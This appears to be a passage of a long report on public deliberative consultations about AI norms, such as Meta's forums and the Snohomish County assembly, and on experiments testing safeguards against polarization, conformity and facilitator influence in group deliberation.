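In the medical-advice consultation, a recording would preserve the carer's distinction even though the note-taker left it out. Software that looks for the suggestions furthest from the final norms might still miss the distinction. "Give the dose on the leaflet" and "Refuse questions about dosage" cover the same subject in similar words, so a similarity measure could easily rate them as close, although one permits what the other forbids.

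## What do the AI consultations held so far show?

People often changed their answers after discussing AI, in some cases by 10 to 20 percentage points. In Meta's forums, participants became more supportive of user control and more opposed to chatbots and devices that act without the user's knowledge. But the organisers have mostly published results for whole samples, so readers can see how far the American average moved on a proposal but not what happened in the discussion groups of about ten people, where any polarization or conformity would have occurred.

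### Six consultations

Five of the six consultations below were Deliberative Polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run. Meta sponsored three of these, on chatbots, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), and AI glasses and other wearables. Six companies, including Meta, took part in the fourth, the Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents. The lab organised the fifth, on AI regulation. The sixth consultation was a citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, near Seattle, on the local government's use of AI.

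| Consultation | Participants | Who set it up | Facilitator | Control group | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, chatbots (October 2023) | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Meta and Stanford | Software | 1,108 people | Private questionnaire |
| Meta, AI agents (October 2024) | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Meta and Stanford | Software | 1,033 people | Private questionnaire |
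| Meta, wearables (November 2025) | 319 in the US | Meta and Stanford | Software | Yes, size not given | Private questionnaire |
| Industry-Wide Forum (November 2025) | 503 in India and the US | Six companies and Stanford | Software | None mentioned in the public summaries | Private questionnaire |
| National deliberation on AI policies (October 2025) | 202 across the US, 52 in Colorado | Stanford | Not stated in the public summary | 273 and 67 people | Private questionnaire |
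| Snohomish County (May–June 2026) | 29 at the final vote | The nonprofit Civic Genius, with the county council's support | Eight people | None reported | Anonymous votes |

### Who chose the questions?

Meta picked the four countries for its 2023 forum. Democracy Technologies, which sent an observer, reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should deal with users, including whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that had worked on earlier Meta forums, wrote the educational materials and later analysed a sample of the discussions.

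The 2024 forum started from a stronger assumption, that AI agents should be proactive. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), one of the forum's two main questions was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences for users". A participant who wanted an agent to wait until asked would have had to object to the question itself.

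The forum on wearables shows how a list of options can leave out a concern that participants raise. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report (2026) describes three proposals about what AI glasses should record. The glasses could select what to record automatically, get the wearer's approval first, or record only when the wearer told them to. Participants worried about strangers who might not want to be recorded, but none of the proposals required anyone to ask the strangers. Support for the third proposal reached 85.5%, which shows that people preferred it to more automatic recording, but not that they thought the wearer's permission was enough.

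Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives its guiding questions as how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. The second could be a market research question. Outside reviewers, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions, checked the briefing for balance, but a balanced briefing on where agents are valuable still doesn't address whether companies should build them.

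According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the national deliberation took its proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Outsiders can compare the questions with the law's text and see what the organisers left out, though basing questions on a law doesn't make them neutral.

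### Who took part?

The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its opt-in panels for the 2023 forum. About a third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those the organisers then invited attended. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say they generalise to each country's population.

This kind of weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. In the survey that Collective Constitutional AI cites, about the same share of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The two surveys asked different questions at different times, but the forum probably attracted many people who were unusually familiar with chatbots.

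This may matter less than it seems, because users and non-users generally had similar views. Non-users tended to be more cautious, but Chang and colleagues report that the gaps usually narrowed during the event as both groups changed their views.

In Google DeepMind's STELA project, published in 2024, researchers held separate discussions about language models' answers with members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. People may speak more freely within their own group, but separate discussions can't show which norms they would still support after hearing objections from outsiders. Like other focus groups, these were better suited to finding out what people care about and why than to measuring how much discussion changed their views.

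### How far did opinions move?

The figures below are for American participants in Meta's 2023 and 2025 forums. In each case, the remaining participants chose the middle of the scale.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed (2023) | 43.7% → 34.0% | 35.7% → 51.8% | 10.4% → 3.9% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them (2023) | 67.3% → 78.0% | 12.0% → 9.1% | 10.6% → 2.5% |
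| AI glasses should decide for themselves when to record (2025) | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| AI glasses should ask the wearer before recording (2025) | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there (2025) | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public (2025) | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

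Much of the change came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Support for letting chatbots use conversations that the user can delete rose by 10.7 points, while opposition fell by only 2.9 and the share of people who didn't know fell by 8.1. Support for glasses that ask before recording rose by almost 5 points, but opposition also rose, and the average score barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.61 on a scale from 0 to 10. A company could truthfully announce the rise in support even though participants were, on average, hardly more favourable than before.

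The people who stopped answering "don't know" may have learned enough to decide, or a confident participant may have swayed them.

Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 7 to 11 points in all four countries in 2023. Participants in each country deliberated separately and in their own language, so a few unusual groups are unlikely to explain the pattern. But all four countries used the same proposals and software, and a slant in either could have lowered support in all of them.

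Participants became more cautious about some things but not others. The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to tell users that it was a bot every time it answered fell from 33.6% before deliberation to 19% afterwards, while more people preferred an occasional reminder or a notice on registration. This is plausibly because they had thought about how annoying constant reminders would be.

Participants also became more positive about AI in general. Stanford's wearables report gives the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives in ten national samples from the three Meta forums. This share rose in all ten, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% during the 2023 forum and from 38.2% to 47.2% during the 2025 forum. The 2025 sample started 11.6 points lower than the 2023 sample.

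Group polarization can't easily explain the American increases, because fewer than half of the participants were positive at first (although many of the others may have been neutral). Participants may have learned about uses of AI they hadn't considered. They may also have enjoyed a weekend paid for by a technology company, or adopted the outlook of the briefing and the experts. Meta benefits from the result whichever explanation is right, so the result deserves a closer check than most.

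Participants in the wearables forum learned much more about AI vocabulary than about how the systems work. The share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12% to 13%. This knowledge may be enough to decide whether glasses should record strangers, but it is a poor basis for judging what a model can reliably do.

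### What a control group can separate

Opinions can change between two questionnaires without any discussion, for example because of a scandal in the news or because the first questionnaire started people thinking. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who said they had used a chatbot rose by almost 12 percentage points between the two questionnaires. Some had presumably tried one in the meantime, and others may have realised that they already had.

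A control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't attend the event:

change among participants = outside events + effect of answering twice + effect of the event

change among controls = outside events + effect of answering twice

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of the whole event, including the briefing, the experts, the facilitator, the other participants and any wish to please the sponsor. Suppose support for refusing questions about doses rises by 12 points among participants in the medical-advice consultation and by 3 among controls. The event then accounts for 9 points. All 9 could come from a pharmacist's clear explanation, or 4 could come from people who didn't want to contradict the retired surgeon. The controls' answers would be the same in both cases.

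The subtraction also requires the two groups to be alike. In 2023, the organisers drew both from people who had expressed interest, which is better than using the general public as controls. But 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire, whereas only 39% of those invited to the event took part. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may react to new information differently from people who only fill in a questionnaire.

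Chang and colleagues' report compares the changes in the two groups. The wearables report doesn't, although the control group's stated purpose was to isolate the effect of the event. It compares the groups only before the event, when they were similar in age, gender and education and differed on two proposals. It gives no answers from the control group after the event, so the 2025 figures in the table above are only before-and-after changes.

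Stanford compared the national deliberation's results with both control groups, but its public summary leaves the opinion changes to a separate final report. The Colorado sample, with 52 participants and 67 controls, is small for such a comparison. If individual answers there varied about as much as in the 21 earlier Deliberative Polls, where the average participant moved by a fifth of the scale, the margin of error would be about 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale. Only 3 of the 33 average shifts in the wearables forum were larger than that.

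### What happened inside the groups?

The wearables report and the public summaries of the 2024 forum, the Industry-Wide Forum and the national deliberation contain no measure of polarization, of the spread of views within groups, or of differences between groups. Chang and colleagues' much longer report on the 2023 forum has chapters on gender, age, education and chatbot use, but none on the small groups. The forums that software facilitated also had no individual facilitators to compare.

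Whole-sample averages allow a rough check for polarization. When the sample clearly leans one way on a question, most randomly formed groups will too, so the sample's average should move much as the groups' averages do. The wearables report gives average scores before and after the event for 33 opinion questions. The average moved further towards the side it already favoured on 17 of them and the other way on 16. The net movement was about 0.17 points out of 10 towards the favoured side. On the 0 to 1 scale that Luskin and colleagues used for the earlier polls, this is 0.017, compared with their average of −0.022.

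The larger shifts were less evenly divided. Of the 16 statistically significant shifts, 12 went further towards the side that participants already favoured. So there is no sign of strong polarization overall, but when opinion clearly moved, the existing lean usually grew. The majority may have had better arguments on those questions, or people without an opinion may have adopted the one they heard most often. The count is also rough, because eight of the questions repeated earlier ones but applied them to a future in which many people wear AI glasses.

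The spread of opinions narrowed in the Deliberative Polls that *DeliberationBench* drew on, which included the 2023 forum. In the wearables forum, the number of proposals on which urban, suburban and rural residents had significantly different views fell from ten to two, while the number on which views differed significantly by education rose from one to seven. The education result rests partly on about 14 people who hadn't finished high school, so it is weak evidence that discussion made the views of people with different levels of education diverge.

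The closest thing to a published measure of facilitator influence comes from the wearables forum, where 20% of participants agreed that the software had "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". They may have had in mind its prompting of groups to consider both sides, which it is designed to do. Other participants may have been influenced without noticing, since people in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had yielded. More than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part.

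At the 2023 forum, the observer from Democracy Technologies saw people who had the opportunity to speak but kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. Many speakers didn't realise that they could end their turn early, so groups sat in silence until the 45 seconds were up. The observer could also see a live transcript and a chart of each person's speaking time, so the platform collects much of the data needed to study the small groups.

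Before meeting, 56.5% of participants in the wearables forum used a chatbot, which was another source of influence. It answered questions only from the briefing materials, so it could make a long booklet easier to use but couldn't supply an argument that the booklet had left out.

### A closer look at Snohomish County

Journalists watched the Snohomish assembly and interviewed its members, so more is known about how its human facilitators behaved. Organisers sent out 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents, and some accounts credit all 40 with the result. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in making the final recommendations. (A company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly supported that article.)

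The remit again concerned how to use AI more than whether to use it. The National Civic League's announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, said the assembly would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Hillary Moralez, a sceptical member, had hoped to stop everything. In KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), she says she now understands that this is "completely not an option". The remit had ruled out her original position before she arrived, though she may also have had good reasons to change her mind, since she came to see how AI could help with translation.

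Another member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators were dismissive when people raised AI's environmental effects and kept telling them to get back on point. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that she also pointed to the remit as the question the assembly had to answer.

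Both accounts can be true. The facilitators may have had no view on data centres and still affected the outcome by enforcing the question they had been given. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, which the facilitators put in an appendix after some negotiation. This preserved the ideas, but the rest of the assembly had less chance to improve or reject them.

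Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support. Greene Barrett adds that a large screen showed the count as the votes came in. Anyone who waited to vote could therefore see which way the majority was going. The effect on their votes may have been small, and nobody seems to have measured it.

The assembly passed 35 of more than 50 recommendations, including telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system and having an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which few people would oppose. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79% of the vote and failed because it needed 80%. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. The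 final report also lists the proposals that had majority support but fell short of 80%, so readers can see how close this one came.

Youngblood noted that different small groups came up with similar ideas, and took this as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. That is possible, but the groups had the same remit and heard the same speakers, who included technology executives but no county staff. The organisers also moved members between tables, so the groups weren't independent.

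None of the published accounts mentions a questionnaire before and after the assembly, so the evidence of opinion change comes from interviews. Moralez became more open to some uses of AI, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had arrived enthusiastic, began to give more weight to its social effects. Both moved towards the middle, but two interviews can't show how the views of the other 27 members changed. FIDE North America, which had advised on the design, was also due to evaluate the process.

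### What did the sponsors change?

Meta made no agreement before the 2023 forum about what it would do with the results, according to Democracy Technologies, and some participants were unsure why the company was consulting them. Meta's page on the Industry-Wide Forum reports that people were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from location or language. The page does not name any product or policy that Meta changed in response.

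In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, Joelle Pineau of Cohere, another sponsor, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". The public may well share Cohere's priorities, but when a finding confirms what a company was already doing, outsiders can't tell whether the consultation influenced the company. Companies may also have made changes without announcing them.

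Snohomish County's council had supported its assembly with a resolution in advance. Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation, but that it would be disappointing just to file them away. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026, though this doesn't commit it to adopting anything. Residents can compare the 35 recommendations with any rules the county eventually passes, whereas it is much harder to hold a company to a general finding that people want "safeguards".

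## Which safeguards have been tested, and what did the tests find?

Discussion rules enforced by a facilitator can reduce polarization. In a Finnish experiment, like-minded groups became slightly more extreme without the rules and slightly less extreme with them. Other safeguards have had mixed results or side effects. For example, asking people to state a position at the start seems to reduce the group's influence on them, but it may also make them less willing to change their minds.

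Researchers tested these safeguards on subjects such as immigration, city planning and university coursework. The subject closest to AI norms was police use of facial recognition.

### Mixing people who disagree

Organisers mix people with different views so that each group hears arguments it would otherwise miss. In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) tested how this mixing affects opinions about immigration. They surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku, Finland, excluded people with moderate views, and invited supporters and opponents of immigration to a day of discussion in spring 2012.

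The 207 people who attended sat in groups of about eight. Within each side, the researchers randomly assigned people to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four members from each side. Every group heard the same basic facts and received written rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views. Trained facilitators stepped in only if someone dominated, withdrew or was disrespectful, or if the conversation stalled.

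Another 369 people had volunteered but only answered the questionnaires. On a scale from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour), opponents among them moved up by 0.50 points and supporters moved down by 0.51. The last column of the table subtracts these changes.

| | Before | After | Change | Change relative to people who only answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
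| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the like-minded groups did not systematically polarize, because the opponents became more moderate. The last column shows, however, that these opponents moderated hardly more than opponents who stayed at home, while supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.8 points further in the direction they already leaned.

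The people at home may have moderated their views because the questionnaires made them think about immigration, as the researchers suggest. Some probably also qualified for the study because their first answers were unusually strong for them, and later gave more typical ones. Either process would have affected the participants too. The comparison is still imperfect because the opponents of immigration who turned up held milder views than those who were invited but didn't.

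Opponents moved much further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, while supporters hardly moved. The supporters may have had better arguments, or opponents may have found their view awkward to defend in front of people who disliked it. The opponents' new views lasted at least three weeks, which is some evidence that they weren't just being polite. Like-minded groups learned as much as mixed ones. Across all participants, the share of correct answers about immigration rose from 43% to 63%.

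The main difficulty with mixing is recruitment. The researchers invited 183 people from each side, but only 86 opponents came, compared with 121 supporters. A developer that wants people who distrust chatbots in every group may have similar trouble recruiting them.

### Rules and a facilitator in like-minded groups

All the groups in the immigration experiment had rules and a facilitator, so it can't show what effect these had. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2014 experiment that tested this directly. The researchers recruited 187 Finnish speakers with clear views on the status of Swedish, a national language in Finland and a compulsory school subject. After receiving the same factual information, everyone joined a like-minded group for two hours, in person or by video.

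The researchers randomly assigned people to two versions of the discussion. In one, a facilitator enforced rules about listening, showing respect, giving reasons and letting everyone speak. In the other, the group had no rules and the facilitator only watched.

| Average change on a scale from 0 (against Swedish) to 14 (in favour) | With rules and active facilitation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of Swedish | +0.32 | −0.25 |
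| Supporters of Swedish | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Polarization, both sides combined | −0.16 | +0.31 |

The two sides moved apart when they talked without rules, but when they had rules, opponents moderated a little and supporters did not change their views. Opponents who talked without rules also became more doubtful that having two languages benefits the economy, while those with rules became less doubtful.

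The difference in polarization is 0.47 points, or about 3% of the scale. Even the groups without rules polarized only slightly, perhaps because two hours with strangers influences people much less than years in a community of people who agree. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and treated members of the same group as independent.

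There was no sign that the facilitators pushed everyone towards one side. The average opinion of all participants moved in favour of Swedish by about 0.13 points with active facilitation and 0.08 without it.

Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the facilitator only together. If the rules, which cost almost nothing, produced most of the benefit, an organiser could get most of it without paying a professional facilitator or giving anyone the power to steer the group.

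For a developer consulting its own regular users, the package looks worthwhile, though it can't correct the bias in recruitment.

### Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice

A turn-taking rule is meant to keep participants from dominating the discussion. In some of the Yale groups that discussed coursework, students could speak for only a minute at a time, and no one could speak again until everyone had been given a chance. Spada and Vreeland assigned this rule to groups at random, separately from the facilitators' scripts.

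In the first discussion, the rule raised support for the less popular option, the long paper, by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 31). In the second, support for the popular exam fell by 8 points under the rule, but the drop could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because students in the same group influenced one another.

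The two results are more consistent than they look, since the majority option lost support both times. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the second discussion had too few dissenters for the rule to protect. The rule also combined a time limit with a guaranteed turn, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

In a group of ten, an opening round of one minute each uses ten minutes of the meeting, and some people will have little to say. The rule would give the carer a minute before the retired surgeon could speak twice, but if he went first, she would still have to contradict him. Starting with a different person on each topic might help, although the Yale experiment didn't test that.

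### Stating a position at the start

People who have already committed to a view might be harder for the group to sway. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested this with 122 students in Geneva who discussed whether long-term foreign residents should be able to vote and stand for office. About 44% of the students were foreign citizens.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to twelve groups of about ten and compared three ways of opening a 75-minute discussion. In four groups, the facilitator asked everyone to state and justify a position straight away. In another four, members introduced themselves without taking a position. The remaining four began with relevant values, principles and facts, and members took a position only after about 40 minutes. Facilitators only decided whose turn it was to speak.

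| How the discussion opened | Average change in view (0 to 10) | Average size of change, ignoring direction | Did knowledge improve? | Change linked to a group that started 1 point more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position first | 0.02 | 1.03 | Yes | 0.17 |
| Values and facts first | 0.07 | 1.20 | Yes | 0.49 |
| No position | −1.37 | 1.83 | Not detectably | 1.14 |

Students in the groups that opened without positions changed their minds the most, and the direction depended heavily on the other members' views. According to the researchers' model, a student would become about 2 points less favourable to foreigners' rights if the median view of the other members was 6, and almost 1 point more favourable if it was 8.5. In the other two conditions, the link between students' changes and their group's starting view was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

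Explicit arguments for extending political rights made up 13% of contributions in the groups that began with positions, but only 2% in those that did not. Students in the latter groups may have become less favourable partly because hardly anyone argued for extending those rights.

With only four groups per condition, one or two unusual groups could have produced much of the pattern. There is moderate evidence that group influence was stronger without positions than with positions first, but the difference from the groups that began with values and facts is small enough to be due to chance.

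The experiment also left out briefings and experts to isolate the discussion. Deliberative Polls discourage early statements of position too, but they supply arguments in other ways, so they may not have the same problem. Every student in Geneva privately filled in a questionnaire beforehand, but this was evidently not enough to protect the groups that opened without stating positions.

Public commitment may lead people to defend a position to save face. If the carer announces at the start that the chatbot should read out leaflet doses, she may find it harder to back down when a pharmacist explains the danger for patients with kidney disease. Less opinion change is therefore an improvement only if the changes it prevented would have been unjustified.

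### Reflecting in private first

Private reflection could let people work out what they think without committing themselves in front of others. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy by text: funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for low-income people), or live facial recognition by police.

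Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some chatted with a language model, answering questions about their beliefs, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video.

| | AI-guided reflection | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the policy before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
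| Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing, during discussion, of the gap between the members furthest apart | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who had talked to the model changed their minds earlier, but no more overall. Their discussions also scored higher for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments, and about 62% of these groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The same language model led the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores could have favoured a style it had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

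AI-guided reflection improved discussions only in groups whose members disagreed, not in the 88 one-sided groups, so it may do little where polarization is most likely. Writing alone did not improve discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The evidence for that difference in views is weak because it was one of many exploratory comparisons.

It is unclear whether the greater convergence after AI-guided reflection is a good result. People who talked to the model said they understood their opponents' reasons better, which may have helped them find common ground. But they all talked to the same model and could have picked up the same way of looking at the issue. Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three conditions, which is evidence against a strong influence from the model, though averages could hide an influence on only some people.

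The difference between AI-guided reflection and the video may also be smaller than it seems. The researchers report that the gap narrowed in each condition, but not whether it narrowed reliably more after AI-guided reflection than after the video. The figures cover only the discussion, so they don't show which groups finished closest together.

Convergence, like any opinion change, can come from learning or from giving in. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) reject the common assumption that polarization is suspicious and moderation desirable. An organiser shouldn't count convergence as a success without knowing why it happened, especially if the developer's own model guided the reflection.

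Seven minutes with a chatbot costs very little. Writing alone is even cheaper, but on this evidence it isn't a good substitute.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot is meant to reduce conformity. In simple judgement tasks, anonymity reduced conformity but did not eliminate it. The evidence from deliberation is less clear. Baccaro and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment on nuclear power by Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, who compared groups that decided by secret ballot with groups that had to write a common statement. Opinion changes did not differ systematically between the two, but knowledge increased more in the groups that wrote a statement. People may pay closer attention to the facts when they have to produce something together.

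So a secret ballot may have a drawback that is easy to miss if it replaces joint work. An organiser can avoid this by asking groups to draft a norm together and then having each member vote on it privately. The organiser also has to keep the running count secret, which didn't happen in Snohomish County.

### Supplying a missing viewpoint

A group can't consider an objection that nobody raises, so Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried using a language model that listened to a discussion and invented personas to represent people who were affected but absent. They used it with 19 students at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability. Most of the students already supported environmental action.

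The students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts. The tool then proposed three characters, such as the owner of a small local business, each with a background and a political leaning. After the students chose one, the tool showed what that person might object to and what the discussion had left out. At least two groups later recommended questions about how green policies affect small businesses.

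Students agreed strongly that the tool prompted discussion of missing perspectives. They found its suggested questions less useful because these were often general or repeated their own. Their reported empathy for people who disagreed with them rose over the day, but they also took part in other discussions, and the study had no comparison group. The study therefore shows that students liked the tool and used some of its ideas, but not that it improved their conclusions.

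One student warned that the tool could become a poor substitute for bringing in different people. The risk is serious because language models tend to predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately and can caricature them. A simulated patient might tell the medical-advice group she is worried about cost, when real patients care more about not having to explain their illness again.

Real people may also have more effect. In the Finnish immigration experiment, opponents who had an immigrant in their group became about 0.8 points more favourable than other opponents did, controlling for whether the group was mixed. This shows that the immigrants influenced opponents' views, but not necessarily that those views improved.

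Fulay and Roy used the tool at a sensible stage, when participants could still put questions to experts. An inaccurate character does little harm at that point because the experts can correct the mistake, but it could do more damage just before a vote.

### Do people need to talk at all?

Private deliberation would avoid conformity, domination and most facilitator effects, but it may also lose some benefits of public deliberation. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues compared the two in 2017 with the help of two US senators, Mike Crapo and Thom Tillis (*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*). The 402 participants were the senators' constituents, and they knew that the researchers would report their views on immigration reform to the senators.

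About half of the participants joined an hour-long online text discussion with a facilitator. A quarter worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire designed to stop them from skipping ahead. The rest could see the same information but were free to ignore it. Everyone then answered 41 questions on subjects such as satisfaction, knowledge and trust in government.

| Improvement over people who only had access to the information (percentage points of each scale) | Group discussion | Private deliberation |
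|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Attitude to the session | 10 | 4 |
| Feeling of having learned or changed one's mind | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers about immigration policy | 4 | 7 |

Group discussion had clearly larger overall benefits than private deliberation, but mainly in how people felt about the experience. Private deliberation did at least as well on factual knowledge, and the difference could be due to chance. People without degrees, non-white participants and those who dislike conflict showed no sign of gaining less from group discussion, but the sample was too small to rule this out, and 81% of participants had a degree.

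The benefits of talking may be somewhat overstated, because 32 people who attended a discussion never completed the survey, and they may have enjoyed the discussion less than those who did. Minozzi and colleagues think it plausible that the costs of group discussion outweigh its benefits.

The experiment didn't compare the policies people ended up supporting, so it can't show whether discussion improved or distorted their opinions. Other research suggests that much opinion change in a consultation happens before the discussion. Minozzi and colleagues cite Goodin and Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury, in which jurors' attitudes changed most while they were absorbing information, much as in the South Korean consultation on nuclear reactors.

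For many questions about AI, then, a good briefing and a private questionnaire could be enough. Discussion is most valuable when participants know things that the organisers don't. For example, participants who only read the medical-advice briefing wouldn't learn that people who lose the leaflet often guess too high, unless the organisers had thought to include it.

### How much should the facilitator do?

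The powers that let facilitators protect a group from its loudest members also let them influence the result. In 2019, three small groups in the German city of Magdeburg tried very different degrees of facilitation. Seventeen residents had up to three hours to suggest how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians.

- **No facilitator:** Five people organised themselves. One man proposed a way of working, took charge and did 31% of the talking. The group stopped after an hour and three quarters, leaving many topics unfinished.
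- **Varied exercises:** A facilitator led seven people through individual, paired and group tasks, including phone calls to acquaintances who might think differently. This group was the most satisfied and the most willing to work with others on city projects.
- **Strict turns:** Five people spoke one at a time, and only to the facilitator, who wrote their points on flip charts. They interrupted least and reported hearing the widest range of perspectives, but they also found it hardest to contribute ideas.

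In all three groups, speaking time was similarly unequal and the two people who spoke least were women. The strict facilitator protected each person's turn without making the turns equally long. Each style was tested with only one group, so the members' personalities could explain any of the differences, and the results are best treated as illustrations of what each style can feel like. In much larger experiments, Farrar and colleagues found that active and passive facilitators led to the same opinions on average.

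Strict facilitation also concentrates power in the facilitator. When everyone talks to one person, who also writes down what they say, that person's unnoticed bias can affect both the discussion and the record.

How much of that power facilitators should have depends on the group. Active facilitation is probably worth the risk if nearly every group starts out on the same side, because polarization doesn't cancel out across such groups, whereas the leanings of independent facilitators partly do. Mixed groups with a balanced briefing seldom polarize much, so a facilitator who only manages speaking turns may be enough. Software can manage the turns instead, as it did in the Finnish Citizens' Parliament.

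It is harder for a facilitator to stay neutral when protecting a minority. Spada and Vreeland suggest that a facilitator could be especially effective at defending minority opinions from group pressure, but in their experiment, facilitators did this by arguing for the minority option, which organisers try to prevent. Guaranteeing the carer a turn to speak is much safer than arguing her case.

Training and neutrality pledges are the usual safeguards against facilitator influence. The Finnish immigration and Geneva experiments used trained facilitators, but neither compared them with untrained ones, so the results don't show what training adds. Training probably helps facilitators enforce rules consistently, but it could also give them the same habits.

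A facilitator's pledge not to argue for an option is weaker protection, because facilitators can influence a group without noticing. Spada and Vreeland cite research by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak in which neutral facilitators made a process seem fairer, but how fair a process seems is a poor guide to how much the facilitator influenced it.

A short script that limits facilitators to procedural remarks is easier to check than a pledge. It may also reduce differences between facilitators, though the Yale experiment had no unscripted facilitators for comparison. Training and pledges are still worth having because they are fairly cheap and may prevent obvious misconduct, but they aren't evidence that a consultation was free of facilitator effects.

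### Grading the safeguards

In this table, "tested" means an experiment compared people or groups with and without the safeguard, whatever the result. "Indirect" means the support comes from related findings or from a trial without a comparison group. "Customary" means organisers rely on the safeguard, but none of these experiments isolated its effect.

| Safeguard | Distortion it targets | Grade | Result | Main cost or risk |
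|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups | Polarization | Tested | Large shift on one side, little on the other | Hard to recruit both sides |
| Rules enforced by a facilitator | Polarization | Tested, as a package | Slightly less polarization in like-minded groups | Pay, and possible facilitator effects |
| Everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice | Domination | Tested | Helped the minority option once, unclear the second time | Time |
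| Stating a position at the start | Group influence | Tested | Less influence and less opinion change | People may dig in |
| AI-guided private reflection | Shallow discussion | Tested | Better discussion where members disagreed | The model may frame the issue |
| Writing alone first | Shallow discussion | Tested | No better discussion, perhaps more extreme views | A few minutes each |
| Secret ballot | Conformity | Tested | Less conformity in simple tasks, no clear effect on opinions in deliberation | Less learning if it replaces joint work |
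| Private deliberation instead of discussion | All group effects | Tested for knowledge and satisfaction, not for distortion | Similar knowledge, lower satisfaction | Loses what participants could teach one another |
| Less active facilitation | Facilitator effects | Tested | No difference in average opinions | Less help for quiet members |
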